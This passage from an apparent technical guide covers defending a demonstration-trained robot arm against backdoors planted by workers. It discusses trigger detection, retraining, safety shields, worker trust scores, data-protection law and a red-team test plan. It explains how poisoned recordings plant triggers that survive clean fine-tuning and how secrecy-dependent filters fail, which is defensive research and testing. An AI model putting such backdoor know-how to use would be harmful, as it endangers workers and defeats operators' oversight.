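In a test of the same attack on a real arm, *TMT*'s detector caught every triggered run and flagged no clean ones, while TrustVLA caught none. An older, simpler anomaly detector also had a perfect score, so the real-arm test may have been easy. In simulation, when the attack made the gripper open too early, the alarm came an average of about six policy decisions after the trigger appeared, which may be too late to save the part. A detector that stops the arm should bring it to a safe hold, because cutting the power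 could release whatever it is carrying.

### Repairing or replacing the policy

Fine-tuning did poorly because the policy already behaves well in scenes without the trigger, so sound demonstrations of those scenes give it nothing to correct. Huang and colleagues found the same thing in simulation, where further training on clean data left 85% to 90% of the attack's success in place. Some of the apparent improvement came from the robot getting worse at everything.

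Repair works better when training includes the trigger. In an early experiment, *TMT* trains a copy of the poisoned policy to choose the same action with the trigger present as the original chooses in a normal scene. For three attacks in simulation, this raised task success with the trigger from almost zero to between 92% and 96%, and changed success without it by at most 2.2 percentage points.

However, somebody has to know the trigger to create the matching scenes. A company that has found the tape could use this method, but it also knows which recordings went into the policy, so it can more easily drop all the recordings from whoever planted the trigger and retrain from a pretrained model it trusts. It should then repeat the runs with the tape. Repair is more useful when the backdoor came with a downloaded model and no clean version is available.

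### Safety shields and safe-looking mistakes

A safety shield takes a different approach. It checks each movement before the robot makes it, whatever the policy's reasons for choosing it. One common kind uses a control barrier function, a number $h$ that is positive when the robot is in a safe state and negative when it is not. In simplified notation, the shield permits a movement from state $s$ to state $s'$ only if

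$$\frac{h(s')-h(s)}{\Delta t}+\alpha\,h(s)\ge 0$$

Here $\Delta t$ is the duration of the movement and $\alpha$ sets how cautious the shield is. Suppose $h$ is the distance from the gripper to the nearest hand, minus 10 cm, and $\alpha$ is 2 per second. When the gripper is 30 cm from the hand, $h$ is 20 cm and the gripper may approach at up to 40 cm per second. At 15 cm the limit is 10 cm per second, and at 10 cm the gripper may not come any closer. The robot therefore slows down before it reaches the boundary instead of trying to stop there.

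*Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a shield that lets ordinary users define what counts as unsafe. People demonstrate both safe behaviour and near-dangerous situations, for example by moving an arm close to a stationary robot, and the system learns $h$ from both. As the robot works, the system samples many possible actions from the policy, discards those that break the rule and carries out the average of the rest, or the closest safe action if the average also breaks the rule. In a real task, cutting food with a knife, the shield eliminated safety violations, and the robot completed 12.5% more of its work than with conventional methods.

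Such a shield can guard against a backdoor even if nobody knows the trigger. If the tape makes the arm swing towards a colleague, the shield blocks the swing. Letting users at the cell help teach the shield is convenient, but a saboteur could label a dangerous approach as safe, so the engineer's measured limits should take precedence. A learned boundary can also be slightly wrong. In one of Yang and colleagues' simulations, 3.3% of runs still ended in danger.

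A shield also doesn't check whether the work is correct. Zhang and colleagues give the examples of a robot that smoothly drops a workpiece, inserts a battery the wrong way round or places an object in the wrong container. Every movement may stay within the shield's limits on speed, force and distance, but the wrongly inserted battery could still hurt someone much later.

The company needs a check on the finished work that does not depend on the learned policy. A scale under each tray could detect a part of the wrong weight, and an electrical test could find a reversed battery. When the robot makes an error, the company should save the camera footage, the instruction and the starting pose. After several errors from the same trigger, comparing those records with records of normal work is probably the quickest way to find the trigger.

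## Updating trust in each demonstrator over time

A trust score is a running estimate of how likely a person's next demonstration is to be sound, updated each time someone checks one of their recordings. In the cell, the scores could help the company decide how many of a worker's new recordings to check and how much weight to give them in training. Most research on trust in robotics is about whether people trust the robot. Lange, Kirtay and Hafner (2023), in *From Human to Robot Interactions*, note that few researchers study the reverse, a robot's trust in people.

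### Skill and honesty need separate records

A worker may record a bad demonstration by accident or on purpose. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021) makes the same distinction for robots, calling failure at a task a competence violation and an intentional act against a person's interest an integrity violation. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) also separates beliefs about a partner's competence from beliefs about the partner's willingness to cooperate.

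A single act can raise the estimate of a person's capability and lower the estimate of their integrity. In the experiment in *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (2024), people could collect points for themselves or for a task they shared with a robot. The researchers treated points collected for oneself as a possible sign of both capability and lower integrity. A saboteur who hides a backdoor in smooth, successful demonstrations is an extreme case of someone both very skilled and dishonest.

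Suppose a new hire, who normally drops 20% of parts, and the fastest assembler, who normally drops 2%, each drop a part in three of their last ten recordings. Assume a saboteur would also drop 20%, and the company starts with a 1% probability that each worker is a saboteur. For the new hire, that probability should stay at 1%, because an honest beginner is just as likely as a saboteur to drop three parts. For the assembler, it rises to 71%, because three drops are about 240 times as likely from a saboteur as from the assembler working normally.

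That calculation leaves out worn grippers, sore wrists and faulty parts. If there is a 5% chance of one of these problems, and it also causes 20% of parts to be dropped, the probability of sabotage falls to 16% and the probability of an innocent problem is 78%. These inputs are invented, but it is realistic that an innocent problem is more likely than sabotage. When a skilled worker suddenly starts failing, the company should inspect the equipment and talk to the worker before it considers sabotage. A single score would have fallen in the same way for both workers, so it couldn't distinguish the one who needs practice from the one who may need a new gripper.

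Evidence about skill also goes out of date sooner. Sun and colleagues found that training made people much better teachers, so the company should start a new competence record after a worker completes training. Training is no reason to erase evidence that the worker tampered with recordings.

### Counting sound and bad demonstrations

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a simple score for buyers and sellers who meet online. Applied to a worker with $g$ sound and $b$ bad demonstrations, it is

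$$\text{score}=\frac{g+1}{g+b+2}$$

The extra 1 and 2 represent a starting belief that every rate of sound work, from 0 to 100%, is equally likely. A newcomer therefore starts at 0.50. After seven sound demonstrations and one bad one, the score is 8/10, or 0.80. After 98 sound and 10 bad, it is 99/110, or 0.90.

A newcomer with eight sound demonstrations and no bad ones also scores 0.90, but on much less evidence. Under the same starting belief, there is a 5% chance that the newcomer's true rate is below 0.72, compared with about 0.85 for the worker with 108 demonstrations. The company should therefore store the counts of sound and bad demonstrations as well as the score.

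The formula also allows partial marks, so a demonstration that is sound until the part lands too hard could add 0.5 to each count. Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to transactions of higher value, so that many trivial successes can't build a strong reputation. The company could, for example, give a demonstration of clearing a jam five times the usual weight, provided it sets this rule before anyone records a demonstration.

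Reviewers make mistakes too, and Jøsang and Ismail discount feedback according to the record of whoever gives it. If a second check has upheld all three of a reviewer's earlier verdicts, that reviewer's approval of one demonstration adds 0.5 to the sound count instead of 1. If three verdicts were right and three wrong, the approval adds 0.29. The discount should depend on the person's record as a reviewer, since being good at assembly doesn't make someone a careful judge of recordings.

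The company should count only demonstrations that someone has checked against the engineer's limits or the trusted reference set. If it counts unchecked ones as sound, every undetected poisoned recording will raise the saboteur's score.

### What forgetting costs

In the example of 98 sound and 10 bad demonstrations, the bad ones might all be the latest, and a score of 0.90 would hide that sudden change. Jøsang and Ismail address this with a forgetting factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Before adding each new result, the company multiplies both existing counts by $\lambda$. With a factor of 0.9, the 98 sound demonstrations count as only 3.5 by the end of the bad run, and the 10 bad ones count as 6.5. The score is then 4.5/12, or 0.37.

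| Forgetting factor | Score after 98 sound demonstrations | Score after 10 more, all bad | Sound demonstrations needed to return to 0.80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (nothing forgotten) | 0.99 | 0.90 | None |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.85 | None |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | Impossible |

An honest worker could have the same run of results if, for example, a camera slipped one afternoon and spoiled ten recordings before anybody noticed. With a factor of 0.9, the worker would then need 15 sound demonstrations to get back to a score of 0.80 and 34 to get back to 0.90. If the company stops people with low scores from recording, the worker can't raise the score.

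Fast forgetting also helps a saboteur regain trust. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, someone who spoils one demonstration in every 20 keeps a score between 0.82 and 0.90, even if the company catches every bad one.

ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, proved that forgetting limits how certain a score can become. By their formula, a record with a decay factor of 0.9 counts for at most ten observations, however long it is (they write eight, which doesn't match the formula). With a factor of 0.5, a single bad event after five good ones raises the estimated chance that the next event is bad to about half. They argue that forgetting is a mistake if a person's behaviour is stable, and note that there is no established way to choose the factor. They cite a suggestion to use $1-1/m$, where $m$ is roughly the number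 of observations over which behaviour stays the same. For a worker whose skill changes little over 100 demonstrations, that gives 0.99.

The company could avoid the choice by keeping two scores for each worker, one with no forgetting and one with a forgetting factor of 0.9. If a worker has 0.90 on the first and 0.37 on the second, either the worker or something around them has recently changed. The company should then talk to the worker and inspect the station. If the camera was at fault, the company should remove the ten recordings from the worker's record.

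### A robot that learns who is tricking it

The beta formula doesn't explain why a result was bad. In *Would a robot trust you?*, Vinanzi, Patacchiola and colleagues (2019) built a model that represents what the other person believes as well as what they do. They based their test on a psychology experiment with 90 children aged three to five. Adults advised the children which of two boxes held a sticker, and each adult pointed either always to the right box or always to the wrong one. Only the five-year-olds could tell the helpful adults from the deceptive ones.

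The robot's software builds a separate Bayesian network for each person, which is a set of linked probabilities where evidence about one item changes the estimates for the others. The four items are where the person believes the sticker is, where the person points, where the software locates the sticker, and where the robot looks. If the sticker is on the right, a person who points left has made a mistake if they believe it is on the left, but is playing a trick if they know where it is.

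In the test, people sat across a table from Pepper, a humanoid robot. Six times, each person placed a sticker in one of two positions and advised the robot where to look. The robot followed the advice every time, and the software recorded whether the sticker was there. The robot then used each person's network to decide where to look. When a helper pointed left, the network gave a 65% probability to looking left. When a tricker pointed left, it gave 35%, so the robot looked right and found the sticker. A second version of the software, which could not represent deception, gave 65% in both cases, so the robot was tricked, as the younger children had been.

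The experiment did not test whether the robot could recognise an honest mistake. Everyone had placed the sticker themselves and so knew where it was, and the successful version of the software treated all misleading advice as deliberate. To tell honest mistakes from deliberate deception at the cell, the company would need evidence of what a worker knew, such as whether they had received the new assembly instructions before fitting the part the old way.

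The model also gives the robot a starting attitude to strangers, based on how other people have treated it. For each remembered event, the software calculates an importance value:

$$v=\frac{|I-H|}{\Delta t+1}$$

Here $I$ is how surprising the event was given that person's record, $H$ is the average surprise in the record, and $\Delta t$ is the number of time steps since the event. Suppose someone has helped nine times and tricked the robot once. If the calculation distinguishes only between help and tricks, the trick has a surprise of 3.32, a helpful act has 0.15, and the average is 0.47. Three steps later, the trick has an importance of 0.71 and a helpful act of the same age has 0.08. The software makes three copies of any memory with an importance above 0.6, two of any between 0.3 and 0.6, and one of any below 0.3, except that it discards those at or below 0.005. It then draws five memories,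 adds a left-right mirror image of each, and builds the stranger's network from these ten.

A betrayal counts three times as much as a helpful act when the robot updates its trust in strangers, but it has only the ordinary effect on the robot's trust in the person who played the trick. In simulations, robots that had met mostly trickers tended to distrust the next person they met. A company that copied this method would lower a new hire's honesty score because of a predecessor's sabotage. Past newcomers' results are a reasonable guide to a new hire's initial skill, but a poor reason to suspect that person of sabotage.

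Vinanzi, Cangelosi and Goerick (2021), in *The collaborative mind*, extended the work to a simulated robot arm that helps a partner arrange four blocks by a rule. If the robot trusts the partner, it hands over the next blocks. Otherwise, it takes over and corrects the arrangement. This raised the success rate from zero to 97% with a partner who always broke the rule, and by an average of 33 percentage points across seven simulated partners.

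The trust model did not help with a partner who followed the rule 50 times and then broke it 50 times. By the end, the robot's memory held 54 good episodes, including four it had started with, and 50 bad ones, so it never stopped trusting the partner. Half the attempts failed, as they would have without the model. This version also treated accidental and deliberate failures alike. The robot always trusted whoever had taught it the rule, but at the cell, the people who teach the robot are the ones the company needs to assess.

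A later model by Patacchiola and Cangelosi (2022), in *A Developmental Cognitive Architecture for Trust and Theory of Mind*, adds trial-and-error learning and reproduces two psychology experiments on the humanoid robot iCub. These experiments support keeping a separate model of each person, but they are very different from motor demonstrations. The sticker game has two possible answers, and the robot finds out at once which is right. A demonstration contains hundreds of movements, may follow any of several good methods, and may do harm only when a trigger appears months later. A person who always lies about the sticker still helps the robot, which can look in the other place, but a badly inserted part doesn't show the robot which movement would have been right.

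### Do learners prefer cautious teachers?

Mesto and Cruz (2025), in *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, report that a learning program overwhelmingly chose a cautious, low-reward teacher over more ambitious ones. They suggest that a robot with several demonstrators would probably also prefer safe, consistent guidance. However, their experiment provides little support for a company relying on a robot to choose safe teachers.

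The learner was a program finding its way across a simulated grid, and the five teachers were programs that had learned the same route under different rewards. The learner took advice from whichever teacher had the highest total of past rewards.

| Teacher | Reward for reaching the goal | Reward for each step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High reward | +100 | −0.1 |
| Low penalty | +10 | −0.01 |
| Balanced | +10 | −0.1 |
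| High penalty | +10 | −1.0 |
| Conservative | +5 | −0.05 |

The learner chose the conservative teacher 93.16% of the time and the high-reward teacher 1.49%. Mesto and Cruz attribute this to the learner's early failures, during which a teacher with small step penalties loses less, gets chosen more often, and builds a lead.

However, the low-penalty teacher has a smaller step penalty than the conservative one and twice the reward for reaching the goal. It loses 1 point for a failed attempt of 100 steps, compared with 5 for the conservative teacher, and gains 9.8 points for a successful attempt of 20 steps, compared with 4. If the explanation were right, the low-penalty teacher should have been chosen most often, yet it and the balanced and high-penalty teachers together received only 5.35% of the choices.

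The teachers also differed in where they started training and how much they explored. Either difference could have affected the result, and so could the selection rule. If the first teacher asked earns 4 points, the learner will keep asking it, because a better teacher that hasn't been asked still has a total of 0. Nguyen and Oudeyer's robot avoided this by measuring recent progress per attempt and sometimes choosing at random.

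In a separate experiment with a moving goal, Mesto and Cruz found that advice helped only if the teachers were available and correct at least 60% of the time. Wrong advice there was always the worst possible move, which is much worse than an ordinary human error, so 0.6 is not a sensible cut-off for a trust score. The lesson for the cell is to compare workers by averages instead of totals and to keep sampling people who have recorded few demonstrations.

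### How a score should affect training

The most direct way to use a score is as a weight in the behaviour-cloning loss. Sojib and colleagues note that a weight can apply to a single action, a segment or a whole recording. A weight based on the person is coarser than any of these, so the company should use it only for recordings that nobody has checked individually. Lowering the weight of a good recording because the worker has a low score would be a false rejection.

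Lowering a saboteur's weight does little to stop them. If nine workers each have a weight of 0.90 and the tenth has 0.37, the tenth still accounts for 4.4% of the training loss. Bühler and Schutera planted a working trigger using about 1% of the recordings. The company should therefore base weights only on competence and treat doubts about honesty as a reason to inspect recordings.

A cap limits each worker's influence, whatever their score. For example, a company might limit each worker to 15% of the total training weight and 25% of the weight in any important situation, such as a jam. The company can meet the 25% limit for jams only if at least four workers have recorded them, so the cap also shows where the company needs more demonstrators.

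A company might check half of a newcomer's recordings and a tenth of an established worker's. If five of 100 recordings are poisoned, a random check of 50 misses all five about 3% of the time, and a random check of 10 misses all five about 58% of the time. The lower rate suits ordinary work, but someone should check every recording of a jam or another rare situation, whoever made it.

Rahman (2025), in *Biomimetic Approach to Designing Trust-Based Robot-to-Human Object Handover*, used a real robot arm to test a live trust score for workers. Each of the 32 participants assembled a car's centre console with the robot. The software calculated the score from the worker's performance and faults at the current step and the one before. When the score was high, the robot passed the worker a screwdriver at 70% of its top speed. When the score was low, it moved at 40% and held the tool at an angle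 that would soften a collision. Compared with a fixed handover, this improved safety, the handover success rate and assembly efficiency, and participants trusted the robot more.

In Rahman's cell, a low score made the robot more careful around the worker without excluding anyone, which is a proportionate response to weak evidence. But the score would be a poor basis for choosing training data, because it combined all the evidence in one number and covered only two steps. A high training score should also never relax the arm's speed and force limits, which come under machinery safety rules.

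### How scores go wrong

If the company used the beta score directly as a weight, a newcomer would start with about half the influence of an established colleague. It would be fairer to base the starting weight on the admission test, which measures whether a robot can learn from the newcomer. In *The collaborative mind*, a partner who succeeded 80% of the time soon overcame the robot's initial distrust, but only because the two kept working together, so the company has to keep giving newcomers chances to record demonstrations.

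Jøsang and Ismail assume that the system has confirmed everyone's identity and that nobody can change it. Factories often break this assumption with shared logins. Suppose three workers record under one login. Two of them make 100 sound demonstrations each, and the third makes 70 sound and 30 bad. The shared login scores 0.90, whereas separate logins would score 0.99, 0.99 and 0.70. A shared login also lets a saboteur damage a colleague's record, and someone with a bad record can start again with a new account. A personal badge at each station, with an automatic logout, would prevent most of these problems. Face recognition would also identify people, but it would collect sensitive biometric data that a badge doesn't need.

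Some people earn trust in order to abuse it. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned through honest sales and by praising each other. A saboteur in the cell could similarly record good demonstrations for months, and two saboteurs could approve each other's work if demonstrators could also be reviewers. Forgetting old evidence doesn't prevent the first act of sabotage, because the score falls only after someone discovers it. Caps and full checks of rare situations limit the damage beforehand.

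A score can also favour workers who do what the majority does. Suppose software accepts a demonstration only if it matches the current policy, which has learned to insert parts left side first. A worker who inserts 20 parts right side first, all correctly, gets a score of 1/22, or about 0.05. The worker's recordings then carry less weight, so the next policy is even less likely to include the method. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) mentions an existing technique that corrects quality scores for a bias towards frequent behaviour. A simpler option is for the company to judge each part by whether it fits.

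Lange and colleagues describe another model, in which a robot's trust in a partner depends on how much processing the partner's behaviour requires. In a workplace, this measure might favour people whose movements are already familiar to the robot, whether or not they are reliable.

### What to record with each demonstration

To find out why a score fell, the company needs to know how each recording was made.

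| Record | What it helps the company find out |
| --- | --- |
| Person, stored as a code | Whose recordings to check or withdraw |
| Time | Whether failures began after a particular event |
| Station | Whether a camera or gripper is faulty |
| Software version | Whether an update damaged the recordings |
| Reviewer and verdict | Whether one reviewer is unusually strict or lenient |

Suppose eight of ten bad recordings come from one worker, but the station and version records show that all ten were made at the same bench after a software update, and that this worker uses the bench most. The update is then the most likely cause, and the company can test this by asking someone else to record at that bench with the old version.

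The company also needs to keep a list of the recordings used to train each policy and the weight given to each recording. If it later discovers sabotage, it can use this list to identify which robots to stop. The list also lets the company remove one person's data.

### Withdrawing a worker's recordings

When a worker asks the company to stop using their recordings, or the company decides to remove them, the company should first use the worker's code to find every copy and any demonstrations that a world model generated from the originals. If the recordings are in the trusted reference set, or were used to train a filter for assessing other people's work, the company also has to rebuild that set or filter.

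Deleting the recordings doesn't change a policy that has already learned from them. The reliable way to remove their effect is to go back to a model that never used them, usually the original pretrained model, and train it again on the remaining 900 recordings. Training the old policy further is not a substitute, because backdoors often survive it. Influence functions are not a substitute either, because their estimates are less reliable when a tenth of the data is removed at once.

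Before replacing the old policy, the company should check which situations the remaining demonstrations no longer cover well. If the worker supplied most of the demonstrations of jams, somebody else needs to record more. Once the new policy passes its tests, the company has to install it on every arm that used the old one and delete the old policy, including backups when they expire.

Recordings are much harder to withdraw once they have left the company. A developer that has bought footage from thousands of workers may be unable to find one person's recordings, and is unlikely to retrain a large model for a single request. The contract should therefore require the buyer to keep the codes, and it should specify when a withdrawal takes effect. Waiting for the next scheduled training run is reasonable when a worker changes their mind, but not when the data are poisoned.

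### Workers' rights over their scores

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a trust score is personal data if anyone can link it to an employee, even if the company stores a code instead of a name. The company needs a legal basis for keeping the score. Consent is usually a weak one, because employees may feel unable to refuse. The company must tell employees what data it collects, why, and how long it will keep the data. Employees can ask for a copy and have errors corrected. In some circumstances, they can object to the processing or have their data erased.

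The regulation also restricts the use of data for new purposes, so a score meant for selecting recordings should not later decide a bonus. Because the score systematically evaluates employees, the company will often have to formally assess the risks to them before scoring begins. The company should show each worker their own score in private. Rahman's robot displayed its trust score on its face screen, where colleagues could read it in a factory.

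The GDPR generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Giving a recording less weight probably doesn't have such an effect, but taking away someone's paid demonstration work might. Having a supervisor approve whatever the software recommends may not avoid the rule. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it.

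The EU's AI Act classes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour as high-risk, and requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using one. A simple counting formula may fall outside the Act's definition of AI, but an expertise estimate learned from recordings probably falls within it. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules, so the company should check which already apply.

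National law can add to these rules. In Germany, for example, a works council has a say over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. For people who film themselves through a digital labour platform, an EU directive requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close their account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Rules vary widely outside the EU, and the workers in India and China who record much of the world's robot data may have weaker rights over that data.

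The need to trace sabotage conflicts with the duty not to keep personal data longer than necessary. One compromise is to store the list that links codes to names separately, let only a few people open it, and delete a worker's entry when the last policy trained on their recordings goes out of use. The employer can delete the scores as soon as the person stops demonstrating, unless an investigation is open.

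A worker who disputes a score should be able to see the recordings behind it and have a second reviewer judge them without knowing who made them. If the second reviewer passes eight of the ten bad demonstrations in the earlier example, and the engineer agrees, the worker's score without forgetting rises from 0.90 to 0.97. The company should then recheck the other recordings that the first reviewer rejected.

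## Testing the safeguards in a shared workplace

The company running the cell now has physical limits, a filter for recordings, caps on each worker's influence and trust scores. It does not yet know whether these safeguards work together, or how much they hinder honest workers. A safety officer can find out by asking trusted staff to pose as bad demonstrators and counting how many of their demonstrations get past the safeguards. The tests start with recordings, then use a robot arm behind guards, and put people near the arm only in the last stage.

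### Approving a robot that keeps learning

For decades, factories kept people safe from robots by keeping the two apart. By 2014, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was preparing guidance, TS 15066, for robots that share a workspace with people. The guidance required experts to assess the finished robot, workplace and task before use. Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014), in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, pointed out that this conflicts with letting workers teach a robot on the spot, because experts can't assess a task that nobody has taught yet. They concluded that each newly learned task, and the learning process itself, needs its own safety assurance.

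The company has to test the trained robot as well as the recorded demonstrations, because a robot may move differently from the person who taught it, and a safe demonstration can lead to an unsafe movement. Eder and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot learned to swing up a pendulum. Its hand moved quite differently from the demonstrator's because the robot had a different hand and grip.

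The paper suggested doing part of the assessment while the robot acts, using a monitor to block movements that break fixed safety requirements. The safety shields described earlier work this way. The paper also suggested testing new behaviour in a virtual workplace first, but this requires a good model of both the robot and the people, who differ from one another. For a small cell, it is probably more practical to start with stored recordings and a guarded arm.

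### Stating the threat and setting the pass marks

The test plan begins with a written description of the threat. For the cell, it could be: "One of the ten workers wants parts to end up in the wrong tray. This person chooses how to demonstrate and what is on the bench, and knows how the filter works, but cannot change stored files." A second description could cover three workers who rush.

The plan should also list what it does not cover. Staff who play bad demonstrators can't reveal a backdoor in a downloaded model, for example, so the company needs separate checks on its suppliers.

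The company then sets the pass marks before anyone sees a result. The marks below are examples. "Plain training" means behaviour cloning on all the recordings, without safeguards.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Example pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean success rate | Share of successes without the trigger | At most 10 points below plain training |
| Attack success rate | Share of attacks that work with the trigger | Below 5% for each trigger |
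| False rejection | Sound demonstrations rejected, as a share of all sound demonstrations | 5% overall, and fewer than 12 in 100 for any worker |
| Bad demonstrations accepted before detection | Number that enter the training data before the company catches the first one | 3 on average |
| Harm-weighted failures | Harm points per rollout | No more than plain training |
| Throughput | Correctly finished parts per hour, including stops | At least 90% of plain training |

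The fourth measure matters because a few bad recordings can be enough to plant a backdoor. If the company has a chance $p$ of catching each bad recording, an average of $(1-p)/p$ get through before the first catch. An average of nine get through if it catches 10% of them, and one if it catches half. To meet a pass mark of three, the company must catch at least 25%.

Weighting failures by harm distinguishes minor mistakes from dangerous ones. Suppose a misplaced part counts as 1 harm point and a reversed battery as 50. One robot misplaces 10 parts in 100 rollouts and averages 0.10 points per rollout. Another misplaces three parts and reverses one battery, and averages 0.53. The second robot has the higher success rate, 96% against 90%, but does more harm. If a robot strikes a person harder than the contact limit allows, the company should end the test rather than assign points, because otherwise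 enough good work could make up for an injury.

Measuring throughput shows whether the safeguards make the robot too slow to be useful. Suppose the arm finishes one part a minute and a trigger detector wrongly stops it in 9% of cycles, as the *TMT* detector did in its worst simulated case. If each stop takes two minutes to clear, output falls from 60 parts an hour to 51, and somebody under pressure to meet targets will probably switch the detector off.

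### What an average can hide

Suppose a robot always fails when a roll of yellow tape is in view, which happens in one rollout out of 200, and succeeds in 95% of other rollouts. Its average success rate is 94.5%. Reliably distinguishing it from a robot that succeeds 95% of the time would take about 35,000 rollouts of each, and there is a 61% chance that the tape never appears in 100 ordinary rollouts. Testers who know the trigger can test it separately in an afternoon, so the company needs people who plant triggers and then reveal them.

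An average can also hide unfair treatment. Suppose ten workers each contribute 100 good recordings and the filter rejects 50 of the 1,000, a false rejection rate of 5%. Each worker could have lost five recordings, or the worker who inserts parts right side first could have lost 41 and the other nine one each. In the second case, the filter has removed almost half of one person's contribution.

Some differences between workers are due to chance. Even if every worker's true rate of lost recordings is 5%, there is an 11% chance that at least one of the ten loses 11 or more recordings out of 100. The example pass mark is 12 because the chance that someone loses 12 or more is 4%.

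Figures for each worker can still hide a pattern in a group. Suppose the filter rejects nine recordings from each of two left-handed workers and four from each of the eight right-handed workers. Nobody reaches 12 rejections, and the overall rate is exactly 5%, but the left-handed workers have recordings rejected more than twice as often. Someone should then watch the rejected recordings to see whether the filter is responding to which hand the worker uses rather than how well the work is done. New hires, each shift and the users of each method are also worth comparing. The data protection rules for worker scores apply to these group figures too, and figures for a group of two people provide little anonymity.

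### Staff who play bad demonstrators

The company recruits six volunteers from elsewhere in the factory, and each records 100 demonstrations. Two play careless workers in a hurry. The other four play hostile workers, who try to teach the robot to use the wrong tray whenever a chosen object is in view. The wrong tray is empty and harmless. Nobody should demonstrate anything that could injure a person, even behind guards, because the trained robot may repeat it unexpectedly.

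Two of the hostile testers know only what an ordinary worker would know. The other two get a full description of the filter and see which of 20 practice recordings it rejects. If the filter catches the first pair but misses the second, it depends on secrecy, and workers will eventually learn how it works from the recordings it rejects.

Each tester needs written authorisation that protects them from disciplinary action, and their test recordings must not affect their own trust scores. The company should tell all workers, and any union or works council, that it will run such tests, without giving dates or testers' names. It shouldn't tempt workers into sabotage to see who gives in. That would test the workers rather than the safeguards, and would give honest workers good reason to distrust the programme.

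An auditor keeps a sealed list of the testers and of every bad recording. The reviewers see coded files mixed with ordinary ones and don't know how many testers there are. They may still recognise a colleague's hands or a new face at the bench, so afterwards the auditor asks them to guess which files came from testers. If they guess much better than chance on recordings that look sound, the result is weak evidence of how they would treat a trusted colleague.

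The company stores the test recordings separately from its production data and records each file's digital fingerprint. Before every later training run, a script checks that none of those files is in the training data.

Engineers also need to test the filter on workers whose recordings they did not use to tune it. If they tune it on all ten workers, it may fit those workers' habits and look fairer than it is. They can instead tune it on eight workers and test it on the other two, doing this five times with a different pair left out each time. Every worker's recordings are then judged by a version of the filter that was tuned without them. The engineers can also tune the filter on sorting and test it on assembly. These tests use stored files and take no robot time.

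### What the filter's verdicts mean

Suppose 10 of the 1,000 recordings are poisoned, and the filter catches 90% of poisoned recordings and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 poisoned recordings | 9 | 1 |
| 990 sound recordings | about 50 | about 940 |

Only about 15% of the flagged recordings are poisoned, so a supervisor who assumes each flag means sabotage will be wrong more than five times as often as right. For even half of the flags to be correct, the filter would have to flag fewer than 1% of clean recordings. Flagged recordings should therefore be reviewed again, which takes about an hour for 59 one-minute recordings.

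The poisoned recording that the filter missed may still matter, because one altered recording among 320 was enough to weaken Bühler and Schutera's robot when the trigger word appeared. A single recording among about 940 may have less effect. The filter has a 35% chance of catching all ten poisoned recordings if its results for them are independent. If the same person made all ten in the same way, the results will probably be similar, so the filter may catch nearly all of them or nearly none. The auditor should report the catch rate for each tester as well as the total.

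The number of workers limits what the test can show. Even if the filter treats all ten workers fairly, it could still treat up to 26% of similar workers unfairly, at 95% confidence. Recording another thousand demonstrations from the same ten people would not lower that figure.

### Testing the trained policies behind guards

The offline test shows which recordings get past the safeguards, but not how those recordings affect the robot. For each hostile tester, the company builds a training set from recordings by nine workers and that tester, and compares four kinds of policy.

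| Training | Recordings | What the rollouts show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | Ten workers | How the robot performs without an attack or safeguards |
| Plain | Nine workers and a hostile tester | Whether the attack works |
| Safeguarded | Nine workers and a hostile tester | Whether the safeguards stop it |
| Safeguarded | Ten workers | What the safeguards cost when everyone is honest |

The second row is easy to leave out but necessary, because the safeguards can't be credited with stopping an attack that would have failed without them. If the attack fails against plain training, the tester should try again with a different object. The company should also run the policy from the first row with the trigger object in view, because an unfamiliar object can confuse a robot even if nobody has poisoned its training data.

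Robot tests often include too few trials to show whether a robot meets a pass mark. Nine successes in ten trials suggest a 90% success rate, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. With 90 successes in 100 trials, it narrows to between 82% and 95%. Even a robot that had no failures in testing may fail in use.

| Trials, none of them a failure | Failure rate that the test can rule out, at 95% confidence | Robot time at one minute each |
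| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Above 26% | 10 minutes |
| 59 | Above 5% | 1 hour |
| 300 | Above 1% | 5 hours |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% | 50 hours |

The same arithmetic applies to attacks. If the trigger never works in 59 runs, the attack success rate is probably below 5%. But a good robot with a true rate of 1% would fail this test 45% of the time. Allowing one successful attack in 93 runs gives the same protection, and the good robot would pass 76% of the time. The company has to choose between these rules before the first run. If it plans 59 runs, sees one successful attack and only then extends the test to 93, the guarantee no longer holds.

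To check the first pass mark, the company needs to compare ordinary performance with and without the safeguards. If both policies have a true success rate of 90%, it needs about 110 rollouts of each for an 80% chance of showing that the safeguards lower the success rate by less than 10 percentage points. For a limit of 5 points, it needs about 445 of each. Finding no significant difference after 20 rollouts of each would not be enough, because a test that small would miss most real differences.

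| Step | Calculation | Robot hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recording by the testers | 6 testers × 100 demonstrations | 10.0 |
| Clean policy with each trigger in view | 4 triggers × 20 rollouts | 1.3 |
| Checking that each attack works | 4 policies × 20 rollouts | 1.3 |
| Testing the safeguards | 4 policies × 93 rollouts | 6.2 |
| Comparing ordinary performance | 2 policies × 110 rollouts | 3.7 |

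The total is about 22.5 hours, slightly less than the company spent on choosing and training its demonstrators. If the safeguards stop all four hostile testers, the company can be 95% confident only that the safeguards would stop more than 47% of similar people. Training can also produce a different policy each time, so the company should repeat the most important comparison with a second trained copy.

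### Stopping a comparison early

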